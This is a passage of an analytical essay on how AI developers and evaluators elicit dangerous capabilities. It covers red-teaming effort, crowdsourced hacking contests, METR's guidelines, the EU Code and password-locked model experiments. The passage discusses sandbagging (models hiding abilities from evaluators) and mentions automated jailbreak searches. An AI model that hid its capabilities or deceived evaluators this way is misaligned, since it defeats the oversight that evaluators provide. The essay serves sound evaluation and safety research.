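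The comparison fails for the whole open-source community, which Clymer accepts is more competent than any red team. The community has far more people, and they try very different things. Once one of them finds a method that works and publishes it, even the least skilled misuser can download it. A developer that releases a model's weights therefore can't hire a good enough team, because the team would have to match the best people who will ever work on the model.

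### What developers and evaluators disclose

Some thresholds concern people far more capable than a lone misuser. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, covers novel chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, describes the threshold as the point where a model lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised experts such a weapon requires. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic based that conclusion mainly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts, in which the model did not show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical guidance.

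*Claude Mythos Preview* and *Section 2*, two pages of an online summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, give some idea of the scale. Two experts in chemical weapons defence tested the model on chemistry and found that it was a useful aid but offered no novel insights. The median rating from Anthropic's expert red-teamers was 2 out of 4, and no expert gave the highest rating. Two people are a poor substitute for a well-resourced weapons programme. A rating is also weaker evidence than a best score, because an expert who doesn't know how to get good work out of a model will rate it too low.

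The quality of the elicitation team matters more when a model is close to a capability threshold. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Because the judgement was so close, a slightly better team might have changed it.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how little time an outside team can have. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and what became the final version on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. The whole evaluation took two weeks. The report's results date from after the bug notice, except where it refers to an early version.

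METR had better access for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version (OpenAI's word for helpful-only), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. METR accessed the model only through OpenAI's servers, and its list of what it received includes neither the weights nor fine-tuning.

The third case, GPT-6 Astra, is the most instructive because two teams tested its hacking ability and got different results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

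OpenAI's own staff did see attacks on hardened targets succeed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts had the model work on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both, and built a working attack on the browser's official release and another on a hardened configuration of the kernel. OpenAI classed the model as Critical, a level a model can reach by developing such attacks on many hardened systems without human help.

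Someone who had only Irregular's results could have argued that Astra was below that level. The two tests are not a controlled comparison, since the targets and the standard for calling a target hardened may have differed. The set-ups also differed, as OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that can work on parts of a problem), while Irregular tested it without public internet access.

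Neither company gives the number of people involved or the hours they worked, which would help a reader decide which team's result to trust.

| Evaluation | People | Time | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | not stated | two weeks | OpenAI's servers; visible reasoning |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | not stated | OpenAI's servers; raw reasoning; helpful-only version |
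| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | not stated | not stated | version not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, browser | not stated | 41 hours of model work | Codex scaffold, web access, 64 subagents |

Developers disclose more about the software they use for elicitation than about the people who do it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what Anthropic published about its set-up, including the tools, the agent scaffold, extended reasoning and the use of helpful-only versions. Such technical details are often incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports and found that all of them covered some items less well, including a detailed list of elicitation conditions.

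OpenAI concluded that Astra was below the Critical level in biology because it fell short on all four of the current tests. On three of them, OpenAI also reports the score of a helpful-only version. The released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35 at predicting how mutations change a protein's function, against a threshold of 0.60. They scored 0.42 and 0.45 at predicting which animals' cells a set of bat coronaviruses could enter, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore explain little of the shortfall.

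But the Critical level in biology includes helping an expert to develop a new threat, and in these tests the model worked without an expert. OpenAI doesn't report the team size or the hours spent on the tests. A reader can rule out refusals as the cause of the low scores, but can't tell whether a virologist working with the model for a month would have raised them.

### Why hours and headcount prove little

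Even if developers published team sizes and hours, the figures would need careful interpretation, because a large effort can go into something other than elicitation. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals on many subjects. That search tests the safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the model performs when it doesn't refuse, which is what an elicitation team has to find out.

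The size of a team is also a poor guide to whether elicitation was sufficient, because colleagues tend to try the same things. If ten people share a scaffold that can't keep a connection open to a remote machine, all ten will have the same problem. Five people from five organisations might find more of the model's capabilities, even if they spend fewer hours in total.

A developer also benefits from a low score, because if its model stays below the threshold, it can release the model sooner and with cheaper safeguards. This can affect the result even if its staff don't cheat. They will probably check a surprisingly high score for leaked answers or faulty grading, but feel free to stop when the score is reassuringly low. Over time, many small decisions about what to check and when to finish lower the final score.

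Developers don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI, for example, classed Astra as Critical. But a reader can't tell how strong the pressure was in a given case, so a low score from a developer's own team deserves more suspicion than a high one. An evaluator who benefits from high scores may exaggerate the danger, but that doesn't undermine a claim that elicitation was sufficient.

Outside evaluators avoid only part of this pressure. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it free tokens and access to models. It also tests some models after release without the developer's involvement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material,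 and it changed none of its conclusions in response to their review. But OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

An outside evaluator may also worry about losing early access to the next model. That gives it a reason to avoid quarrels with the developer, even if nobody mentions that risk.

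### Palisade's crowdsourced contest

A developer can reverse the incentive by paying outsiders to get the highest score. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report two contests that Palisade Research ran this way with Hack The Box, which hosts hacking competitions. In the first, in March 2025, AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges in codebreaking and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). Prizes totaled $7,500.

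Six AI teams entered seven agents, two of which were Palisade's own. One of those two was React&Plan, the design Palisade had used to get its earlier high score on InterCode-CTF. Palisade had chosen the challenges' difficulty so that React&Plan would solve about half of them.

| Agent | Built by | Solved (of 20) | Reported development effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | outside team | 19 | about 500 hours |
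| Imperturbable | outside individual | 19 | 17 hours |
| FCT | outside team | 19 | not stated |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | existing product with a contest prompt |
| Cyagent | outside team | 18 | not stated |
| Project S1ngularity | outside team | 14 | not stated |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | from Palisade's earlier study |

The best outsiders only tied with Palisade's better agent, though Petrov and Volkov present the result as a success for crowdsourcing. The result is more useful for showing how much competent attempts can differ. If Palisade had entered only React&Plan, its in-house estimate would have been 70% rather than 95%, and it might not have found what was missing even after a month of careful work on that agent.

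One person scored 19 out of 20 after 17 hours of work, the same as a team that spent about 500. Nobody could therefore have inferred the score from the hours spent. But the result doesn't prove that the team's extra hours were useless, because a score so close to the maximum left almost no room for the larger effort to show an advantage.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges, and a ceiling on scores was less of a problem. CAI, from an outside team, solved 20 of them (32%), while Palisade's three in-house agents solved 5, 3 and 2 (8% at most). About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, and Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade's software wasn't designed for that.

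Some of these differences may not come from elicitation. Petrov and Volkov don't say which model each agent used, so a team may have done better because it had a better model. They describe the agents in the first contest as fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), written by the top agent's team, calls that agent "mostly autonomous", with minimal human supervision.

The best score in an open contest is still a lower bound, because some capable teams may choose not to enter. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security, and none took part, although another company volunteered. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such firms already have customers and don't need to prove themselves in public. In biology, a developer can hardly give strangers a version of its model that will help design a pathogen, so the second team has to be small and trusted.

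### What a second team's failure is worth

When a developer says its own team couldn't elicit a capability, outsiders will find the claim hard to check. The developer can make it testable by stating in advance the highest score it thinks anyone could get, then giving a second team the same model and tasks and a reward for beating that score. If the second team succeeds, the developer finds out before an attacker does. If the team fails, the claim becomes more credible. How much more depends on how likely the team was to beat the score if it could be beaten.

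Suppose that after the first team fails, an evaluator sees a 20% chance that some available method would take the model past the threshold. A second team, with a 50% chance of finding such a method if one exists, also fails. The evaluator's estimate should then fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%, and a third failure by an equally good and independent team would lower it to 6%. But if the second team works so much like the first that it has only a 5% chance of finding what the first missed, its failure lowers the estimate only from 20% to 19%, and the money spent on hiring it was mostly wasted.

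Evaluators can also use the two teams' results to estimate what both teams missed. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 70% of the second batch are marked, the first batch was probably about 70% of all the fish.

In an invented example, two teams work separately on the hypothetical hacking model, which has 100 tasks and a threshold of 50. The first team gets it to solve 30 tasks and the second 28, with 21 in common. The second team thus solved 21 of the first team's 30 tasks, or 70%. If it solved the same share of all the tasks that the model can solve, there are 28 / 0.7 = 40 of them. In general, for teams that solve *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks with *m* in common, the estimate is

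*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Together the teams solved 30 + 28 − 21 = 37 different tasks, so about three solvable tasks remain that neither team solved. This estimate is uncertain because the overlap depends partly on luck. At 95% confidence, the total number of solvable tasks could be as high as 47, just below the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the teams are independent and that all solvable tasks are equally hard. Real teams break both assumptions in ways that make the estimate too low. Both teams will solve the tasks that suit the methods they share, which increases *m* and lowers *N*. Suppose 20 of the 21 shared tasks were so easy that any team would have solved them. Of the harder tasks, the first team solved 10 and the second solved 8, with one in common. The estimate for the harder tasks is 10 × 8 / 1 = 80, and adding the 20 easy ones gives 100, which is every task in the set.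 An estimate based on one shared task is extremely rough, but the results that gave the estimate of 40 are also compatible with every task being solvable.

Palisade's second contest shows the effect with real scores. Its two best in-house agents solved 5 and 3 challenges. If the first agent also solved all 3 of the second agent's challenges, capture-recapture would estimate that 5 × 3 / 3 = 5 challenges were solvable. If the two agents had only one solved challenge in common, the estimate would be 15. The outside agent solved 20. Capture-recapture can't detect tasks that neither team has any chance of solving, and both in-house agents lacked what most of the challenges required.

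If one team specialises in codebreaking and the other in websites, few tasks will appear on both lists and the estimate will instead be too high, which errs on the side of caution. A developer should therefore choose a second team with a different background, keep it from seeing the first team's scaffold, and publish the results task by task so that others can calculate the overlap separately for easy and hard tasks.

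### What defeats the argument

A newcomer's quick success does the most damage to the claim that elicitation was sufficient. Even a gain that leaves the score below the threshold can undercut the claim if it came easily, as several did when later teams retested published hacking scores. If an outsider raises the hypothetical model's score from 30% to 40% in a weekend, it is still below the 50% threshold, but the original team missed a simple improvement and may have missed others like it.

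The argument that elicitation was sufficient is weaker if the team lacked access that an attacker may have, such as fine-tuning or additional tools, even if nobody gets a higher score. Irregular's agents had no access to the public internet, so their failures on hardened targets are weaker evidence about an attacker whose agents can look things up online.

A team without experts in the subject may not recognise a nearly correct answer or know which hint would fix it. Experts can also be present but not allowed to help. In the browser and kernel tests, OpenAI let its specialists supervise Astra for safety and validate its results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. That was the right rule for finding out what Astra could do alone, and it did not weaken the conclusion because Astra succeeded. If Astra had failed, the tests would have shown little about what a skilled hacker could do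 with it.

Finally, the score may still have been rising when the team had to stop. Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser, and the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the real product's protections. OpenAI reports that the model needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. A team with a one-day limit would have recorded a failure, and a team that stopped at the first success would have shown only that the model could break into a weakened copy. If a team's last gain came the day before its deadline, the deadline probably limited its final score.

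## Published guidelines and statements of compliance

Headcount and hours do not measure how well a team spent its time. A developer can partly address this by stating that the team followed a recognised procedure. The reasoning is that experienced evaluators have written down what competent elicitation involves, and the team did all of it, so its effort was adequate.

Following an elicitation checklist may prevent the usual mistakes without bringing the model near its best score. Similarly, a surgical team that completes its checklist has probably not left a swab inside the patient, but the checklist is no evidence that the surgeon chose the right operation.

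### METR's 2024 guidelines

METR published some of the most detailed elicitation guidelines in March 2024, as part of an example protocol for testing whether a model is dangerous when it acts autonomously. METR (2024) thought the guidelines could also help with other evaluations that depend on a model's capabilities. They are meant to let evaluators estimate what a moderate amount of further elicitation would achieve without doing all of it. Evaluators do this by examining why the model fails and judging which failures someone could easily fix.

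METR's procedure starts with basic elicitation. Evaluators should fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. The scaffold must at minimum let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the results, and manage tasks too long for its context window. Evaluators who have several versions of the model or scaffold should use whichever performs best.

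They then improve the set-up on development tasks, which are separate from the test tasks used for the final score. As they do this, they sort the model's failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Criterion | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
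| Real | No obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after trying to improve it on the development tasks |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it in development and leave what remains |

Evaluators can stop working on the development tasks once they have fixed every spurious failure and addressed all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing as they fix the old ones, they can stop after addressing the five most important causes.

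The second option gives a project an end point, but it weakens the claim that elicitation was sufficient. If new kinds of failure keep replacing the old ones, the model may be getting further into its tasks each time, and its score may still be rising when the team stops. In its evaluation of GPT-4o, METR sorted 152 failed runs into seventeen types, and the five most common types accounted for 113 of them. A team that addressed only those five types could have ignored the other 39 failures, except for any that were spurious.

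### Sorting one failed run

METR's report on GPT-4o includes a run in which the agent had to find the word behind a SHA-256 hash. A hash is a scrambled string that is easy to compute from a word, but recovering the word requires guessing words and comparing their hashes. The agent wrote a script to try every combination of up to five lowercase letters, ran it once and then submitted "fence". METR describes this as a random answer to one of its easiest tasks. If the script had run to the end, it had already ruled out "fence".

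METR's guidelines give three signs that an agent's mistake is spurious: an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it reliably, and it recurs in the same direction. The mistake in this run is probably spurious, because anyone can see that the agent guessed, checking the guess would have taken one line of code, and METR saw GPT-4o give up abruptly in other runs too. The guidelines' examples of spurious failures also include submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left.

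However, the guidelines list giving up on an approach too easily as a tradeoff, since a more persistent agent might waste tokens on hopeless approaches. A second reviewer could reasonably classify the run as a tradeoff. A third might decide that the model didn't think to try longer words, and classify the run as a real failure.

METR's patching experiment gives an idea of how much the choice matters. METR took ten failed runs in which GPT-4o had jumped to an unsupported conclusion, rewound each to that point, and sampled new actions until the agent stopped making the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

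Suppose the hacking model solves 30 of 100 tasks, below the 50% threshold, and 25 of its 70 failures are unchecked guesses like "fence".

| Treatment of the 25 guesses | Score |
|---|---|
| Real: leave as failures | 30% |
| Spurious: patch and continue, with four in ten succeeding | 40% |
| Spurious: count as successes | 55% |

The same transcripts could therefore put the model well below the threshold or above it. The middle figure is also imprecise because it relies on only ten patched runs. The true success rate could be from about 12% to 74%, which would give a score between 33% and 48%.

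In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR warns that evaluators who wrongly treat failures as spurious may overestimate a model's capabilities. Overestimating is the safer mistake when the goal is an upper bound. If only 15 failures had been doubtful, the evaluator could have counted them all as successes and reported 45% without settling how to classify them.

Whether a failure counts as "real" also depends on what the evaluators know at the time. The guidelines count difficulty in using earlier information from the context as a real failure. But a harness that loses the model's reasoning between moves, as the original ARC-AGI-3 harness did, could easily produce transcripts that look like that difficulty, and a careful team might label those failures real.

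### Red flags, review and the final declaration

METR's guidelines include several checks in case evaluators sort failures badly or dishonestly. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests a fault in the elicitation. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests the team has overfitted the set-up. Erratic results on one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point scale, may mean the instructions are ambiguous or the software sometimes crashes.

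METR's guidelines make it harder to lower a score than to raise one. Evaluators may not choose which runs to exclude or repeat in order to reduce the total, and METR treats a significant drop after such choices as evidence of gaming. Evaluators also need specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotes from a known solution, before they exclude a high-scoring task on those grounds. These rules counter the developer's temptation to scrutinise high scores more than low ones.

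METR wants a written explanation of every failed run, and it lists acceptable reasons for leaving a failure in the score: the failure didn't appear on the development tasks, the team tried to fix it without success, the fix didn't carry over to the test tasks, or the failure remained after the team dealt with the five biggest causes. A third party who reads the test transcripts can catch a refusal that someone has labelled as a real limitation. But the transcripts won't show how the model would have done with a method that nobody tried.

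At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers what further elicitation, scale or time would add. METR doesn't expect them to rule out that another team could try 100 strategies and find one that works within a week. That is realistic, but it means evaluators could easily miss a strategy that works, since even a small chance of success per strategy adds up over 100 attempts.

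METR therefore recommends testing the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing later performance with the evaluators' projection. These tests are stronger evidence than the declaration because they measure what the model can do rather than what the evaluators believed.

### What METR has tested since

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it wrote them, it had not run a full evaluation with this method or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described. It advised evaluators to check the procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4, but planned to supply the expected score only after a full trial run.

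The GPT-4o evaluation was a partial trial that used a simple scaffold and little further training. METR classified 78 of the 152 failures as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. If those proportions are typical, most of the difficult decisions will be between spurious and real failures.

The patching experiment's success rate of four in ten may be too high for spurious failures in general, because METR chose a type of mistake that looked especially easy to fix. But the rate could also be too low. Three of the six runs that still failed did so because the agent repeated the same action until it ran out of tokens. That looks like another fixable fault that the first one had hidden, and fixing both might have rescued more than four runs.

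METR also reported that it knew of no simple change (a few hours' work) that would substantially improve the agent. This is close to the declaration in its guidelines. The statement alone would have reassured a reader, despite the 78 spurious failures. A developer that makes such a declaration should therefore also publish its count of spurious failures.

In its short evaluation of the o1 models later in 2024, METR followed much of this approach and still reached no conclusion. Because it found many fixable failures, METR did not treat a low score as reassuring, which was a good use of the method.

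Evaluators still use the guidelines as a reference. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from ten members including the United States, Britain and the European Union, published advice for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) refers readers to METR's example protocol, among other works, for tests of AI agents. METR's recent reports have centred on time horizons, but METR still looks for spurious failures, as in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

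### What the EU Code requires

Appendix 3.2 of the European Union's Code of Practice may be the most important written standard for elicitation. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code voluntary and thinks its safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations elsewhere.

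The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their elicitation techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The Code's examples of what signatories might adjust are test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompting.

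It also requires signatories, at a minimum, to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and to match the way people are expected to use the model. For example, if a developer plans to sell the model inside a coding product, its evaluators need a scaffold and tools equivalent to that product's.

Some guidelines require following a process, while others require reaching a result. The owner of a building might be required to get the lift inspected every year, or to make sure it can carry eight people. An inspection certificate is enough to prove that the inspection took place, but proving that the lift can carry eight people requires a load test. A claim of sufficient elicitation is about a result, because it means that the remaining gain is smaller than the margin.

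| Requirement in the Code | Process or result | What would help to show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Use state-of-the-art techniques | Process | A comparison with the best methods known at the time |
| Minimise the risk of under-elicitation | Mostly result | Independent attempts to beat the score |
| Match relevant misuse actors | Result | A named adversary, with its skills, budget and access |
| Match the expected use of the model | Mostly process | Tests with the scaffold and tools that customers will have |
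| Give evaluators enough time and resources | Process | Dates, staffing and compute budgets |

The third requirement comes closest to a claim of sufficient elicitation for misuse. How demanding it is depends on the adversary, whom the developer must identify in its own risk scenarios. The Code's glossary describes one kind of attacker in detail, as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The definition covers hostile operations rather than elicitation, but it gives a sense of scale, since ten people working for three months put in about 600 working days.

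The Code says that giving evaluators at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Five evaluators working for 20 days would put in 100 working days between them, a sixth of the attackers' total. Better access or more skill might make up the difference, but a developer would need to argue that they do. Even 20 days is about twice as long as METR had for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The Code addresses several weaknesses that a statement of effort alone would not reveal. Evaluation teams must have technical skill, knowledge of the subject, and adequate access to the model, including a helpful-only version if one exists. They also need engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. In most cases, the developer must also use independent evaluators. If it searches early but can't find qualified ones, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding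 whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code defines state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so following a best-practice document isn't enough. This standard has the advantage of rising as methods improve, whereas the minimum scaffold in METR's 2024 guidelines would be an ordinary starting point in 2026. But people can disagree about where the forefront is, because a developer may know a better method that it hasn't published, and two methods may each be best for different tasks.

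The European Commission says its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. That is a long interval for elicitation, where new scaffolds have overturned scores within months. Signatories also accept that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so it can hardly establish whether a better team could bring the model past the threshold.

### Advice from NIST, government institutes and developers

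The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The international network's July guidance still linked to that draft.

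The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST's work and deals with elicitation more directly. It warns that evaluators can underestimate a model by leaving it on default settings, or misjudge it by overfitting the set-up to the test. It wants evaluators to record every change they make, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so outsiders can judge whether the final test was fair. Such a record would show readers whether the last few changes were still raising the score.

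The network takes no position on whether running an evaluation with less computation counts as good practice. Its document also excludes problems specific to agents, including scaffold design. A developer who cited the document to defend a low score on a long hacking task would therefore be relying on advice that is mostly about simpler tests.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) checklist for its own experiments. It includes choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot, fixing glaring failures, trying prompting techniques that might help, and reporting negative results. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a team can follow every step using methods that suited the previous model and still get a poor score from the new one.

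Developers' own frameworks also contain commitments. OpenAI aims to match the adversary in its threat model. Committing to this result is more useful than promising to use certain techniques, but an outsider can't check whether OpenAI has achieved it without knowing the adversary's budget, skill and access.

### What three audits found

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute checked what eight developers had each published about one model against the requirements of Appendix 3.2. It found relevant information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It entered "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

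The three developers that did report their methods gave different levels of detail. Anthropic described how it revised its prompts after studying failures in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind gave its agents either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours on machine-learning tasks, about 32 hours in each case. OpenAI said it used custom training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but did not say in which evaluations.

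Even if OpenAI's wording is true, a reader can't tell from it whether a low biology score came from a fine-tuned model. The comparison records only what developers disclosed, so the five with no entry may have done more elicitation than they reported, but outsiders have no basis for assuming they did.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described what developers' safety frameworks have in common but did not score them. Later, in December 2025, SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It assessed the developers' commitments rather than their practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives overall scores from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median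 was 17%, and a framework that combined the best commitment of any developer on each criterion would have scored 39%.

SaferAI found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions. A developer that promised only to fine-tune "as appropriate" can skip fine-tuning and still say that it followed its framework. This matters for statements of compliance whatever the right score for each framework is. The low scores were perhaps to be expected, because SaferAI compared a young field with industries that have managed risk for decades. The grades also involve judgement, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

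Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors, so often nobody had a stated duty to check whether staff had kept the commitments. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Such a law could make companies take their commitments more seriously, but it could also encourage them to write vaguer ones, which are harder to violate.

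The third audit, *Frontier Lag*, covered academic papers rather than developers' safety tests. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026, and 18,574 of more than 112,000 candidates met their criteria. They measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best public model at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

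The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But Gringras and Salahshoor often had to estimate when authors ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap or authors who report dates also tend to test newer models, so the larger figure is uncertain.

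The findings on disclosure don't depend on those estimates. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave the date of testing. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on or off. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether the evaluator turned it on, which is a basic elicitation step. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests, so they don't know how many of the papers' conclusions would change with better models or elicitation.

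VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item reporting checklist that would help readers identify which model and settings produced a score. Its creators acknowledge that it can assess only what authors report. A paper could meet every item by accurately describing a poor set-up.

### How much compliance adds

A credible statement of compliance shows that the team probably avoided the mistakes its guidelines describe. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a low score hides a capability above the threshold. Of that, 12 percentage points come from mistakes the guidelines cover, such as refusals or a missing command line, and 8 come from improvements they don't mention. If the team follows the guidelines perfectly and the score stays low, only the 8 points remain, and the chance falls to 8 / (80 + 8), or about 9%, which is as low as compliance with those guidelines can bring it.

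That is a substantial reduction, but the 12 and the 8 are invented. To estimate the real values, evaluators would need a record of how often teams that followed a procedure missed a capability that the model had, and METR's partial trials don't provide one.

Small shortfalls on several items can also add up to a large one, so an evaluator who marks every item "nearly done" shouldn't assume that elicitation as a whole is nearly complete. *Frontier Lag* illustrates this with nine parts of a set-up, such as the prompt, tools and scaffold. If each part achieves 95% of what it could and the losses multiply, the model reaches 63% of its best performance. At 90% each, it reaches 39%. The hypothetical hacking model's 30% would correspond to a best score of 48% in the first case, which is below the threshold, and 77% in the second, which is above it. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that treating the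 parts as independent is a simplification, because a strong part can compensate for a weak one.

A statement of compliance can be undercut even if nobody gets a higher score from the model. The guidelines may be out of date, for example if they were written for models that reason briefly and the model being tested reasons for hours. The statement may use a term like "state of the art" without naming the methods the team compared. Or the developer may keep the transcripts private, so outsiders can't repeat its sorting of failures. A developer that can't publish transcripts of dangerous tasks could show them to a regulator or a trusted reviewer. Similarly, the EU Code lists giving the AI Office evaluation data, code and elicitation techniques among the ways to show that results are reproducible.

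A large gain by a later team is more serious, but its implications depend on how the team achieved it. If the later team used a scaffold that was public at the time of the first evaluation, the first team probably fell short of a state-of-the-art standard, which would make its statement of compliance wrong. If the scaffold was new, the first team may have complied fully, but its claim of sufficient elicitation was still false if the capability limit it stated covered methods that others might invent later.

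## Experiments in which the hidden capability is known

Evaluators rarely learn how often a careful elicitation procedure misses a capability, because nobody knows what an ordinary model can really do. Researchers can get around this by training a model to hide an ability they have already measured, then seeing how much of it elicitation recovers. This is the only evidence for sufficient elicitation that lets evaluators check their confidence against a model's known ability.

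The usual design is a password-locked model, which performs at its best when a password appears in the prompt and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Researchers therefore have two known scores, *s*ₚ with the password and *s*₀ without it. If elicitation without the password reaches *sₑ*, the share of the hidden ability it has recovered is

*R* = (*sₑ* − *s*₀) / (*s*ₚ − *s*₀).

Suppose a locked model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks with the password and 30% without it. If a team that doesn't know the password raises the model's score to 54%, it has recovered 24 of the 30 hidden points, or 80%. The remaining elicitation gap is at least 6 points. Evaluators of an ordinary model can only guess at the size of this gap.

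### How little training unlocked the first models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on writing programs, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and explaining the error in a faulty program. Without the password, most of the models imitated Pythia-1B, a far weaker model. The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password.

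On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full worked answer contains more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

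Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password, although results varied on MMLU. This is encouraging for an evaluator who has only a few good demonstrations on a narrow range of problems. The experiments provide much less evidence about prompting, because the team made no special effort to protect the models against clever prompts.

### Training curves that flattened too early

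The locked models in the same study also plateaued well below their known ability when the team trained them on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often makes mistakes. Their scores rose above Llama 7B's but stayed below the scores they reached with the password, however many demonstrations the team added. An evaluator without the password could easily have mistaken this plateau for the limit of the models' ability, since they had already outperformed the model they were trained on.

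Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber capabilities relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and say that their result weakens the conclusions such tests can support. The problem will get worse if models surpass human experts at a dangerous task, because nobody will then be able to provide good demonstrations.

Training on correct demonstrations did not always help enough either. When the task was explaining errors in code, the locked model trained on reference answers still scored far below what it scored with the password. The gap nearly disappeared when the demonstrations came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate. The reference answers were correct, but the locked model probably couldn't reproduce them well. A real evaluator would not have had the strong model's demonstrations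 and would have seen only that scores levelled off after training on the reference answers.

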